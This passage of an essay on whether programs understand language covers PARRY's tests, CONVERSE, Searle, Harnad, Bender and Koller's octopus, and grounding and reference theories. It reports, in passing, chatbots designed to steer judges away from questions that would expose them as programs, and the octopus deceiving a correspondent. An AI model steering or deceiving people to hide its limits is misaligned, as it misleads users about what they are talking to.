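That level of fear was one of three numbers that changed during the interview. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, describe how an early version used them. PARRY classified each remark as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult ("You are mentally ill") raised its anger, a threat ("We will give you electric shock") raised its fear, and its mistrust depended on both. A kind or neutral remark lowered all three. PARRY then picked a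 prewritten sentence from a list that suited the remark, the topic and the three levels. If someone insulted it when its anger was high and its fear and mistrust were moderate, it chose from a list of counter-attacks, such as "Do you know what you are doing?"

If nothing matched, PARRY could ask why the interviewer wanted to know, continue its current story, or start a new one. These replies, which Colby calls "desperate measures", steered the interviewer back to subjects the program could handle.

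### A model of the interviewer?

Early versions of PARRY answered "Hello" with "Hi" every time, and critics complained that the program merely reacted to triggers. Colby (1974) replies in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* that by then the answer to "Hello" depended on many things, including a "model" (the quotation marks are Colby's) of how competent and helpful the interviewer was.

Faught and his colleagues report that PARRY had about 50 beliefs that could change during an interview, such as that the interviewer wanted to help or that he wanted to do harm. Each belief had a score from 0, for no information, to 10, at which point PARRY treated it as true. About 150 rules adjusted the scores. A rule could depend on what the interviewer had just said, how polite he was, how often he changed the subject, or PARRY's simulated emotions. "He wants to help" and "he does not want to help" had separate scores,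 so evidence could build up for both. If both reached 10, PARRY registered the contradiction and took no action.

PARRY's scores are only a few numbers, but a number can represent what somebody wants if evidence about his wants changes it and it then affects how the program treats him. The scores meet both conditions, so by the standard set out earlier they are a model of a speaker, and in some ways a fuller one than SHRDLU's record of what its user had already said.

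But the model could represent very little. Colby's group had chosen its 50 beliefs in advance, and they concerned the interviewer's attitude, the progress of the interview and the state of PARRY itself. PARRY could not represent an interviewer's wish to find out whether the patient could pay his rent. The Toronto train program, by contrast, worked out a particular traveller's plan from her words, including the difference between "to" and "from", words that PARRY normally skipped.

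PARRY also kept a flag for each topic that had come up. In a 1972 transcript, a psychiatrist asks what *other* things worry the patient, and PARRY replies, "I thought I told you people get on my nerves." The flag, a crude record of what the psychiatrist has already heard, probably explains the reply. But the reply ignores the word "other", which shows that the psychiatrist remembers the first answer and wants a second.

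### What the judges could tell apart

The test that made PARRY famous provides no evidence about the 50 beliefs, because it used the 1971 version, which had only the emotions. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that either might be a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and asked which patient was the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51 per cent) were right. Colby and Hilf also asked 100 members of a computing association, in case recognising a program required a programmer's knowledge, and 32 of the 67 who replied (48 per cent) were right. Later accounts often mistakenly give the 48 per cent figure for the psychiatrists.

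Guessing would give 50 per cent. With only 41 psychiatrists, though, the result is also compatible with a true success rate as high as 66 per cent, so it doesn't show that PARRY and the patients were indistinguishable. The judges could only read interviews that other people had conducted for another purpose. Colby and Hilf admit that the 1971 version would have failed if expert judges had asked the questions themselves. A member of Colby's group also helped PARRY by retyping the interviewers' misspelled questions before the program received them, which she did not do for the patients.

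Colby's own group found the worst problem with the test. *Validation* (1974), another of his draft chapters, describes a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random from the usual stock, regardless of the question. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the group sent the transcripts, each paired with an interview with a patient, to 200 more. Of the 69 who answered, 34 (49 per cent) correctly identified the program. The random version did just as well as the original, whose result Wilks and Catizone call "a very striking demonstration". Colby concludes that if a random program can pass, the test is probably weak.

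This bears on two of the criticisms that Colby answers in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*. One is that his tests were not severe enough, and he largely agrees and asks for suggestions. The other is that PARRY seemed paranoid only because its ready-made sentences were paranoid, in which case the theory and the rules were "excess baggage". He calls this a weighty criticism. His reply is that something still has to choose the right sentence, and that psychiatrists notice when nothing does, provided that they are asked to rate the answers instead of to spot the machine. The ratings ran from 0 to 9:

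| What the judges rated | Random replies | PARRY | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought disorder (higher is worse) | 5.94 | 3.78 | 2.99 |
| Failure to understand language (higher is worse) | 2.83 | about 2.2 | 0.51 beside random replies, 0.73 beside PARRY |
| Comprehension of language, in a later study (higher is better) | not tested | 5.25, then 5.48 for a new version | 7.42 |

The figures for thought disorder support Colby's reply, since PARRY's rules made its answers much more coherent than random ones. But they make PARRY look slightly closer to the patients than it was, because the patients' score of 2.99 comes from the study of random replies. Colby and Hilf (1973) report in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* that patients scored 2.29 in the study that compared them with PARRY, so the gap was about twice as wide.

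The row on understanding is worse for PARRY. Its score was slightly better than that of random replies, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups, with only 43 and 25 raters, may have been too small to detect a modest difference. Still, this rating came closest to measuring whether PARRY followed what the interviewer said, and it didn't clearly distinguish PARRY from a program that followed nothing. The later study found a significant improvement between two versions of PARRY, from 5.25 to 5.48, which closed about a tenth of the gap to the patients.

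In a further test, which Rapp summarises from a 1981 article by Colby, ten psychiatrists conducted the interviews themselves and judged after each exchange whether they were talking to a person or to PARRY. Five identified the program correctly. This is a better design, but ten judges are too few to show much. Even if psychiatrists could normally spot PARRY three times out of four, a group of ten would quite often produce a result close to this one.

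### "Being a person"

Critics also called PARRY's pattern matching linguistically naive. Colby answers that grammar-based parsers were too fragile for an interview in unrestricted English, and that he was not proposing a theory of how people process language. He needed a program that could recognise enough of the input to answer as a paranoid patient might. This is a fair defence of the design, and the history of SHRDLU and its relatives supports it. But he also claims that PARRY could ignore words and "still grasp the meaning of the message", which is true only when the ignored words don't change that meaning.

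The other complaint was that PARRY was a conjuring trick that answered a few questions well and so led people to assume it could answer many more. Colby replies that a model of a paranoid patient has to model being paranoid, being a patient and being a person. He says PARRY does reasonably well at the first two but concedes that it fails at the third "because of limited knowledge". He doesn't think the remedy is simply to add facts, which he calls theoretically trivial, because extra facts can make a program perform worse unless someone also improves how it uses them.

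Rapp quotes a conversation in which PARRY fails to respond as a person would. The interviewer asks where PARRY would live outside the hospital, and it answers that it lives in San Jose. The interviewer then asks how it would support itself and adds, "When you are out, will you be able to pay rent and buy food?" PARRY replies, "It's about eight o'clock." When the interviewer asks what that has to do with the question, PARRY says that being in the hospital isn't helping, and a little later it brings up bookies.

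Colby's diagnosis of limited knowledge doesn't quite fit this case. The word "when" probably triggered the reply about the time. PARRY treated everything the interviewer typed as a single expression, and Colby's chapter on language recognition lists both "when" questions and subordinate clauses among its difficulties. A parser could have established that "when you are out" was only the background to a question about money. PARRY would still have needed some knowledge of rent and wages to answer well, but it failed before that knowledge mattered. This is a small but clear example of the dependence on syntax described in the previous view.

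Colby was also too quick to call adding facts trivial. Robinson and her colleagues needed three years to work out what knowledge a program needs to discuss assembling a machine, and modeling a person requires considerably more.

### Paranoia as an excuse

An obvious objection to all of PARRY's results is that a paranoid patient is allowed to talk nonsense. Wilks and Catizone, who admire the program, say that people could mistake its stranger processing failures for further signs of illness. Colby says much the same. In one of his examples, the patient complains that some people make him nervous, the doctor says "I bet", and the patient answers that gambling has been nothing but trouble. The program has confused two senses of "bet", but paranoid patients also seize on words in this way, which Colby says "eases the task of simulation".

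The psychiatrists in his studies recorded their thoughts as they worked, and the recordings show them making the excuses. One asked PARRY what it meant, received the reply "Shouldn't I be?", and remarked that his question hadn't worked very well. When he asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, PARRY answered that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this didn't follow, and suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. When PARRY complained to another psychiatrist that it had already said people got on its nerves, he commented "Yes you did" and put the complaint down to irritation.

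A program could still be too incoherent to pass as paranoid. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, report that three clinicians who interviewed early versions diagnosed brain damage, because the program seemed inattentive and gave irrelevant replies. Even these clinicians, however, looked for a medical explanation.

PARRY's success with psychiatrists is poor evidence that it understood them, because its role as a paranoid patient could make a wrong answer convincing. One could defend PARRY by saying that every speaker has a role, and that nobody blames a station clerk for being unable to discuss opera. But the clerk's role only limits what people ask him, and does not improve his answer if he sends a passenger to the wrong platform. This objection matters less for Colby's original aim of imitating how paranoid patients talk,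 because misunderstanding people is part of that.

### Having something to say

Wilks and Catizone think PARRY also succeeded because it had its own topics to raise, as people do. ELIZA only reacted, whereas PARRY kept returning to its grievances about the Mafia and the racetrack for dozens of turns. They believe PARRY probably gave the best overall performance of any conversational program from its release around 1973 until the late 1990s. In their view, decades of theoretical work on dialogue had produced very little that worked in conversation with the public.

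The comparison isn't entirely fair to the theorists. When Wilks and Catizone say that PARRY "never broke down", they mean that it always produced a reply, and "It's about eight o'clock" counts as one. The Toronto program had a harder job because it had to give the traveller the right platform, and always producing a reply would not have made PARRY useful for that.

Their idea about having something to say also applies to sane characters, and they tested it with one. CONVERSE, which they built with David Levy and others, won the 1997 Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the Turing test. It played Catherine, a 26-year-old magazine editor living in New York. Writers prepared scripts on 80 topics, from crime to the Simpsons. The scripts branched according to the user's answers and, where possible, ended the program's turns with a question. The team hoped that if Catherine was interesting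 or demanding enough to keep control of the conversation, the judge would have less chance to ask something that exposed her as a program.

The part of the transcript that Wilks and Catizone publish supports this. Catherine opens with a story from the previous night's news about a lesbian couple at a White House party and asks whether President Clinton was embarrassed. The judge says Clinton wants the gay vote and later doubts that he has any real friends, and Catherine remarks that the judge doesn't like him much. The judge asks her no questions in about ten minutes.

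This answers part of the objection about paranoia, since Catherine had no illness to excuse her mistakes. It also shows how a program can win acceptance by steering people away from what it can't handle, as PARRY did when it failed to match a pattern. But CONVERSE did use syntax. It had a commercial parser, which its makers had to adapt because it had been trained on written prose, not conversation. It also had a thesaurus, a large dictionary of names, and stored facts about Catherine and the people in her life.

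Wilks and Catizone thought a conversational program had to listen as well as talk. A program that never listens soon reveals that it is a program. They describe a good conversationalist as a compromise between someone with something to say and someone who takes in what the other person says. They write that listening is much harder than talking "because it requires understanding". They planned to give CONVERSE a robust parser for English conversation and a system called ViewGen to represent what the other speaker believes and intends.

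## The view that handling symbols never amounts to meaning anything

Some critics think a program that only handles symbols doesn't understand them or mean anything by them, so no parser or model of the speaker could make a program like CONVERSE understand anyone. The American philosopher John Searle argued this in 1980 about programs with handwritten rules. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave a different argument in 1990, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave one about language models in 2020. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, people often conflate objections of this kind under the broad claim that language models lack understanding. But the arguments reach different conclusions, so a program's success can count against one without affecting another.

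### Searle's room

Searle's main target was Schank's work on scripts, including the program that could say whether the man in a restaurant story had eaten his hamburger. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle reports that enthusiasts thought such a program literally understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle calls these claims "strong" AI. He does not object to researchers who only use computers as a tool for studying the mind.

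To test the claims, Searle imagines doing the program's work himself, alone in a locked room and knowing no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols across the batches by their shapes and for choosing which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. An outsider would think both sets of answers equally good, but Searle understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the Chinese stories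 either.

Searle writes that a program's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". He uses "syntax" to mean that the rules identify symbols by their shape alone, not to mean grammar. The rule book could contain a perfect grammar of Chinese, a complete dictionary and every known fact about restaurants, and to the man in the room these would just be more shapes to match. Searle says the argument applies to SHRDLU as much as to ELIZA. He would still have objected if Winograd had given SHRDLU everything that the first view requires.

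The argument also covers language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle was criticising neural networks as well as programs with explicit rules. A language model does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and a person with enough paper and time could do the same sums without learning what any of the words meant.

### The system and the robot

Searle tried his example on AI researchers and collected their replies. Some at Berkeley said that the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger.

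This doesn't settle the matter, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. Your visual system works out distances from small differences between the images in your two eyes, whether or not you know any geometry. Searle would presumably say that the visual system doesn't understand geometry either. His better point is that the correct answers are the only evidence that something in the man understands Chinese, and the dispute is about whether correct answers are enough. But his opponents can make a similar complaint, because he relies on the man's having no sense of understanding Chinese, and a functionalist wouldn't accept that understanding requires such a sense. Functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies as Searle's wider target, defines a mental state by its causal role, not by the material that plays it.

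Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle replies that this concedes that understanding takes more than symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching symbols by their shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises the point by saying that cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese", meaning more symbols that he doesn't understand.

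Searle accepts that machines can think. He regards the brain as a machine that thinks, and he allows that an artificial machine, or a Martian whose head contained different chemicals, might think too if it had the brain's causal powers. But he concludes that running a program is never sufficient by itself for thinking. He leaves it to future science to find out which powers matter, so his argument gives no way to check whether a particular machine has them.

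Searle's argument doesn't predict that a program will fail in conversation, since he assumes from the start that the room can pass a Turing test. The rules could even include keeping a record of what the questioner already knows and adjusting the answers to suit, as SHRDLU did on a small scale. Searle would say that the record is about the questioner only in the minds of the people who write or use the program. No conversation could refute him, but his argument doesn't show what a program can do in conversation.

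### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, agrees with Searle that symbols alone are not enough but thinks that something can be added to them. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads the learner only to more symbols, so she never finds out what any of them mean. A determined adult might still manage it, much as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts, because she already has a language and knows the kinds of things people write about. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a first language. He adds in a footnote that the entire body of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. Learning from text alone in this way is close to how a language model learns.

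His remedy starts with perception. A child who looks at horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on her eyes, and these let her judge how alike two horses are. To recognise something as a horse, she also has to find the features that reliably separate horses from donkeys and other things. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn such features from examples and corrections. The word "horse" is then connected to horses without relying on other words. Once the child has grounded "stripes" in the same way, someone can tell her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and in principle she will recognise the first zebra she sees.

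A learner could ground most words second-hand like this, if they had grounded enough others directly. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) describes how he and his colleagues estimated that number. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. Definitions are circular, so the arrows form loops. They looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would break every loop, because a reader who knew those words could learn all the others from definitions. About 1,000 words are enough, and many different sets of that size will do.

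Harnad's remedy also explains why he disagrees with Searle about robots. Searle can take the place of a text-only program because a program stays the same whatever carries it out, including a man with a rule book. Seeing and grasping, however, depend on what carries them out. A man who matches symbols inside a robot isn't doing the work of its camera and arms, so we can't conclude anything about the robot as a whole from his failure to understand. Harnad therefore proposes a harder version of the Turing test, in which a machine must both talk and handle objects as well as a person does.

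On language models, though, he sides with Searle. The models have not grounded any words directly, so they cannot ground the rest through definitions. He made this case in a conversation with GPT-4, whose replies mostly agreed with him even though he had asked for criticism. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (Harnad, 2025), he calls the models' success at the verbal Turing test "cheating", because they rely on a superhuman collection of crib notes written by people whose words were grounded. He allows that a model can teach new words to a person who already has grounded ones. A dictionary can too, since only the reader has to know what the words in a definition refer to.

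In 1990 Harnad expected ungrounded programs to fail on questions they hadn't been prepared for. He wrote that such a program might describe a scene intelligently but then get wrong whether a phone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room, and he blamed such errors on the lack of grounding. By 2024 he admitted that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him, and he offered only hunches about regularities in very large amounts of text that might help explain them. So a program can apparently say sensible things about phones with much less grounding than he had thought necessary. This removes one reason for believing his claim about meaning, but it doesn't refute the claim, because he had always presented grounding as a problem for theories of the mind and not for useful machines.

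It is also unclear how much grounding Harnad requires. If grounding 1,000 words is enough to support a language, engineers might do it by training a model on pictures as well as text. Harnad's 1990 scheme was mostly about perception, although he expected movement to matter as much. In 2025 he insists that a machine must be able to *do* things with what its words refer to and that its abilities must match a person's, which requires far more than learning to recognise horses and stripes.

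### Bender and Koller's octopus

Searle's argument is about running a program, whereas Bender and Koller's is about learning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, where form is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people can use them to convey:

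M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M is a set of pairs (e, i). The traveller's "The 6.15 to Vancouver?" appears in at least two pairs, one where the intent is to find out the platform and one where it is to buy a ticket. On this definition, understanding means getting from e to i.

A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use the expression. This is roughly what semantics studies. As in Grice's account, the listener starts from the conventional meaning to work out the speaker's intent. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The listener has to know who Napoleon was and also realise that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat.

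They illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself.

The octopus does well at small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. He may notice that these words appear in the same sort of messages as "nails" and "mangos", which B usually answered with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that reply, and A is satisfied. Later a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would fail the Turing test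 at this point if A survived long enough to notice the deception.

A accepts the comment on her catapult because, in their words, she "does all the work in attributing meaning" to it. She assumes that whoever writes English has something to convey. Weizenbaum had said much the same about ELIZA's users. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Bender and others took the idea further in 2021 by calling language models "stochastic parrots", which stick pieces of language together according to probability, without reference to meaning. If so, readers must themselves supply any meaning they find in the text.

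Generous interpretation by the reader explains why people are happy with vague replies, but it can't explain a useful one. Suppose the octopus had told A to shorten the catapult's throwing arm, and the coconuts then flew twice as far. A's generous reading of the advice could not have made them fly farther.

### From form to meaning

Without the octopus, the argument goes like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
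2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information for a learner to work out what they are related to.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

The first statement is a definition, and the second describes how Bender and Koller use the term "language model", which they apply only to systems trained solely to predict text. The argument depends on the claim that expressions carry too little information.

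People's words depend on their intents and surroundings. If they didn't, nobody could work out the intents from the words, just as nobody can fill in a missing column of a table from an unrelated one. Bender and Koller accept this dependence and say that whatever the octopus learns is a reflection of the islanders' intents, so their claim must be that the reflection is too faint. *Understanding AI* (2024) takes the opposite view, that large amounts of text somehow mirror the world.

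The claim is plausible for objects. The octopus could learn everything the islanders ever say about coconuts and still be unable to pick one out from a row of objects. It is less plausible for intents, because people often reveal what they wanted by what they say next. If B misunderstands a request and A writes back "No, I meant the long rope", the octopus has evidence of what A intended the first time. Bender and Koller call it "hopeless" to reconstruct intents from form, but their story illustrates this claim without proving it.

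Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart by playing with a person who spoke it but not from recordings. Bender and Koller conclude that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't expect machines to learn grammar from text, because the Dutch children didn't learn German grammar. Yet Bender and Koller cite research showing that language models learn a good deal of grammar this way, so the children's failure can't show what is impossible for a machine.

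### If the octopus answers well

Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", whereas Searle grants his program perfect answers. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, Koller repeated at the conference that unrestricted communication would eventually expose such a system. Bender said there that the story was about what is missing from the octopus's input, not about when he could fool A. The essay accordingly treats the bear as an illustration. It also notes that the prediction is weak, because it requires only that the system eventually fail some test. A critic can answer every success by asking for a more sensitive test.

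Some of Bender and Koller's examples were more definite. They sent the message about the bear and the sticks to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They also argued that no pure language model could do simple arithmetic. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen soon tried their examples on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which was also trained only to predict text. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear.

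According to the essay, this doesn't refute them, because Branwen had to word his prompts carefully, and repeating park-service advice about bears is not the same as inventing a weapon. That objection is fair for the bear example, but a model that needs careful prompting may have knowledge that a plainer prompt doesn't call for. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and its reply would be a good next line in a story. As the essay points out, this also means that GPT-2's failures were poor evidence that it didn't understand. Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic is harder to defend, since they had said that no pure language model could do it.

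Suppose a model gives A good advice about her sticks, and nobody can find the advice in its training data. Bender and Koller could reply that the model must have learned from more than form. This may well be true of current chatbots. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could learn meaning from pictures, or from conversations with a record of whether people communicated successfully, and companies now train models on images and on people's ratings of their replies. Van Duijn and colleagues add that a model which can act gets feedback from the world. If it deletes a file and can't open it afterwards, it has learned something about "delete". They think this weakens the octopus argument's premise, though the feedback mostly reaches the model as text, and only further training can make what it learned permanent. Bender and Koller could defend their argument with this reply, but the argument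 would then not apply to most of the chatbots that people use.

Another reply is that the model has learned to produce the right words without their meaning. Bender and Koller say something like this about translation. If a model trained separately on text in two languages translated as accurately as one trained on examples of translation, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Early researchers had concluded the opposite from sentences like Winograd's about the fish and the river. Leora Morgenstern gave a similar reply in 2015 when, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, someone asked her what it would mean if a statistical system passed the Winograd Schema Challenge. She said it would mean the challenge was not the test its designers had thought it was. Each of these responses may be right, but someone who gives the same response to every success has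 stopped predicting behaviour and is defending Searle's conclusion instead.

Bender and Koller also expect the octopus to fail because people always have new things to say, so without meaning he would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a program can answer new messages without understanding them or having memorised a reply to each. ELIZA used one template to answer any sentence of the form "You are ...", including ones that nobody had ever typed. A learner can also generalise over form, and only experiments can show how much it can do that way.

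Bender and Koller define understanding as getting from an expression to an intent, which makes a good answer from a model awkward for them. By that definition, a model that reads A's message and designs a weapon she can build in time has apparently worked out what she wanted. They can object that her intent concerns a real bear and that nothing in the model is connected to bears. They would then face Harnad's problem again, because they would have to say what connection is needed beyond the one that produced the right advice.

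The answer would still not show that the model *meant* anything by it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* treats this as a separate objection, that a system needs communicative intentions of its own to communicate with its sentences. The problem is easy to miss in the octopus story because the octopus is lonely and wants A to believe he is B, so he has intentions and lacks only the meanings of the words. One can doubt that a language model has any intentions behind its words, even when its advice about the sticks is good enough to save A's life.

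## The view that the missing knowledge can be learned from text alone

In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. People who think so give different reasons, because they disagree about what meaning is. Text is full of evidence about meaning if meaning consists mainly in how words relate to one another. But if meaning requires a connection to things in the world, they have to explain how a model trained only on text could have one.

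### A word's role among other words

Morris had separated syntax, which relates signs to one another, from semantics, which relates signs to objects. The American philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport thinks semantics can turn into syntax. In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007), he describes how someone learns a word such as "water". At first, words and things are separate, and the relations between them belong to neither. But the learner ends up with representations of the word and the substance, and a link between them, all in her head. For her, the relation between a sign and an object has become a relation between two items in one system, which computers are good at handling.

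Rapaport's example is Helen Keller, who grew up deaf and blind. He regards her situation as a real-life approximation to Searle's room. By her own account, she came to understand language when she learned that everything has a name.

The obvious objection is that a system whose items connect only to each other looks as circular as Harnad's dictionary. Rapaport replies that the brain is such a system. Everything a person receives from the world, and every thought she has about it, takes the form of neurons firing, yet she understands. Searle had complained that a robot's camera would only bring him more symbols, but Rapaport answers that everyone receives only symbols.

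This is a good reply to Searle, but it helps a robot more than a language model. Keller had water running over one hand while her teacher spelled the word into the other, so she had two kinds of representation to link. A model trained on text has only the spelling. Rapaport is cautious about such models himself. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, writes that they operate syntactically, not semantically, and that it is not at all clear that they understand language. (He counts any relation among a system's own symbols as syntax, not just grammar. On his own theory, then, this is less damning than it sounds.)

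Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think a learner can work out much of what words mean without encountering the things they refer to. "Justice" has a meaning although nobody can point to it, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there is no such thing. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. If a country issued stamps of clear glass, or stamps that existed only online, people would still recognise them as stamps, because you pay for one and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. According to conceptual role theory, which Piantadosi and Hill favour, a word's meaning lies mostly in relations like these, so it changes when the related concepts change. For example, once people could pay by credit card, they knew without being told that they could buy stamps with one.

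If a word's meaning depends on how its concept relates to other concepts, a model that assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters has learned part of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill treat how much more it has learned as an empirical question. They expect text to be a good source of meaning because human concepts produced it. An astronomer can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them, and a learner might similarly infer the concepts behind sentences. Piantadosi and Hill accept that Bender and Koller's octopus is missing something, because he doesn't know what a coconut looks like. But they argue that people used the word "water" meaningfully before they knew that water was H₂O.

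A problem for this view is that the same relations among words may fit more than one world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from the word "water", even though it referred to a different substance on each. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues more generally that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, so something besides coherence has to pick out the one that fits our world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) adds that even theories that explain meaning by inference need some interaction with the world, such as someone pointing and saying "this is a cat".

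Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others. It matters at a railway station, where the traveller wants the 6.15 to Vancouver, not a train that plays the same role in another timetable.

### Reference borrowed from other people

The connection between words and things may not have to be inside the model. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It said that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931, but Gödel did that. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, he says something false *about Peano*. His word therefore refers to Peano, although he never met him and his only real belief about him is true of Gödel instead. The word refers to Peano because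 of its history. Luke got it from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would not refer to anyone, because they would have no such history.

Common nouns work in much the same way. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and calls it a beech, she has said something false, so her word "beech" still refers to beeches.

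Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's training data are more than bare form, because the words in them have histories that lead back to Peano and to beeches, whether or not the model can detect this. Whether the model's own words refer depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses them. Mandelkern and Linzen think it looks more like Luke than like the ants, though they don't claim to have settled the question. They also imagine a man called Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen. Most people would say that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano, but a sceptic can say that we are persuaded because Izzy has a human mind.

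Critics object that borrowing a word requires an intention. Luke intends to use "Peano" for whoever other people call Peano, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Kripke, a founder of this account of reference, required such an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without any thought about speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have such a minimal intention. They also discuss two other pairs of researchers who defend the same conclusion differently. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold that models are outside our speech community, but that their words still refer because the models are sensitive to how intelligible their training text is. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think the words refer, but that the standard theories are too human-centred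 to apply.

It is not clear how much a model gains if its words do refer. If Luke's friend photocopies the message, the word on the copy refers to Peano too, but nobody thinks the photocopier has learned anything. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's *words* refer, not whether the model does, and they grant that a model could refer successfully while being badly wrong about the facts. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that such a model has "the fruits of grounding" without the capacity to ground anything. Inherited reference may answer the charge that a model's sentences are about nothing, but it does not explain how the octopus could give good advice about a catapult.

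### Laying words over the world

To learn the missing knowledge from text alone, a program would need text that contains usable information about the world. One suggestion is that relations among words mirror relations among things. For example, "red" may occur near "orange" more often than near "green", and red looks more like orange than like green. If enough relations match in this way, words and things share a pattern, and a learner who had both the words and the things could use that pattern to match them.

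The computer scientist Anders Søgaard and his collaborators have looked for such a match. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) compared four families of language models with three kinds of image model. They found that the language models' representations of words partly converge on the same arrangement as the image models' representations of pictures. How closely the two matched depended partly on how common a word was and how many senses it had.

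The pattern of similarities can help match words to things, but with few words it may not settle every match. Suppose a learner has the words "cat", "dog" and "lorry" and three unlabelled piles of pictures, and knows only how alike any two words are and how alike any two piles are. "Cat" and "dog" are close together, and so are two of the piles, so the third pile must be the lorries. But if cats and dogs are equally unlike lorries, the learner can't tell which of the other piles is the cats. More words help, because "cat" is closer to "tiger" and "dog" is closer to "wolf".

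Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, treat this as a mathematical puzzle. In its simplest form, the learner looks for the pairing π of words with pictures that makes the following sum, over all pairs of words i and j, as small as possible:

Σ (similarity of words i and j − similarity of pictures π(i) and π(j))²

Finding the right match is hard, since even 20 words can be paired with 20 pictures in more than two quintillion ways. Schnaus and colleagues nevertheless matched words with pictures for many sets of categories without using labelled examples. They also built a classifier that names pictures with some success, without giving it any captioned pictures. They call this a feasibility study, and their method included finding sets of categories that were likely to match well, so it doesn't show that the method would work with any vocabulary.

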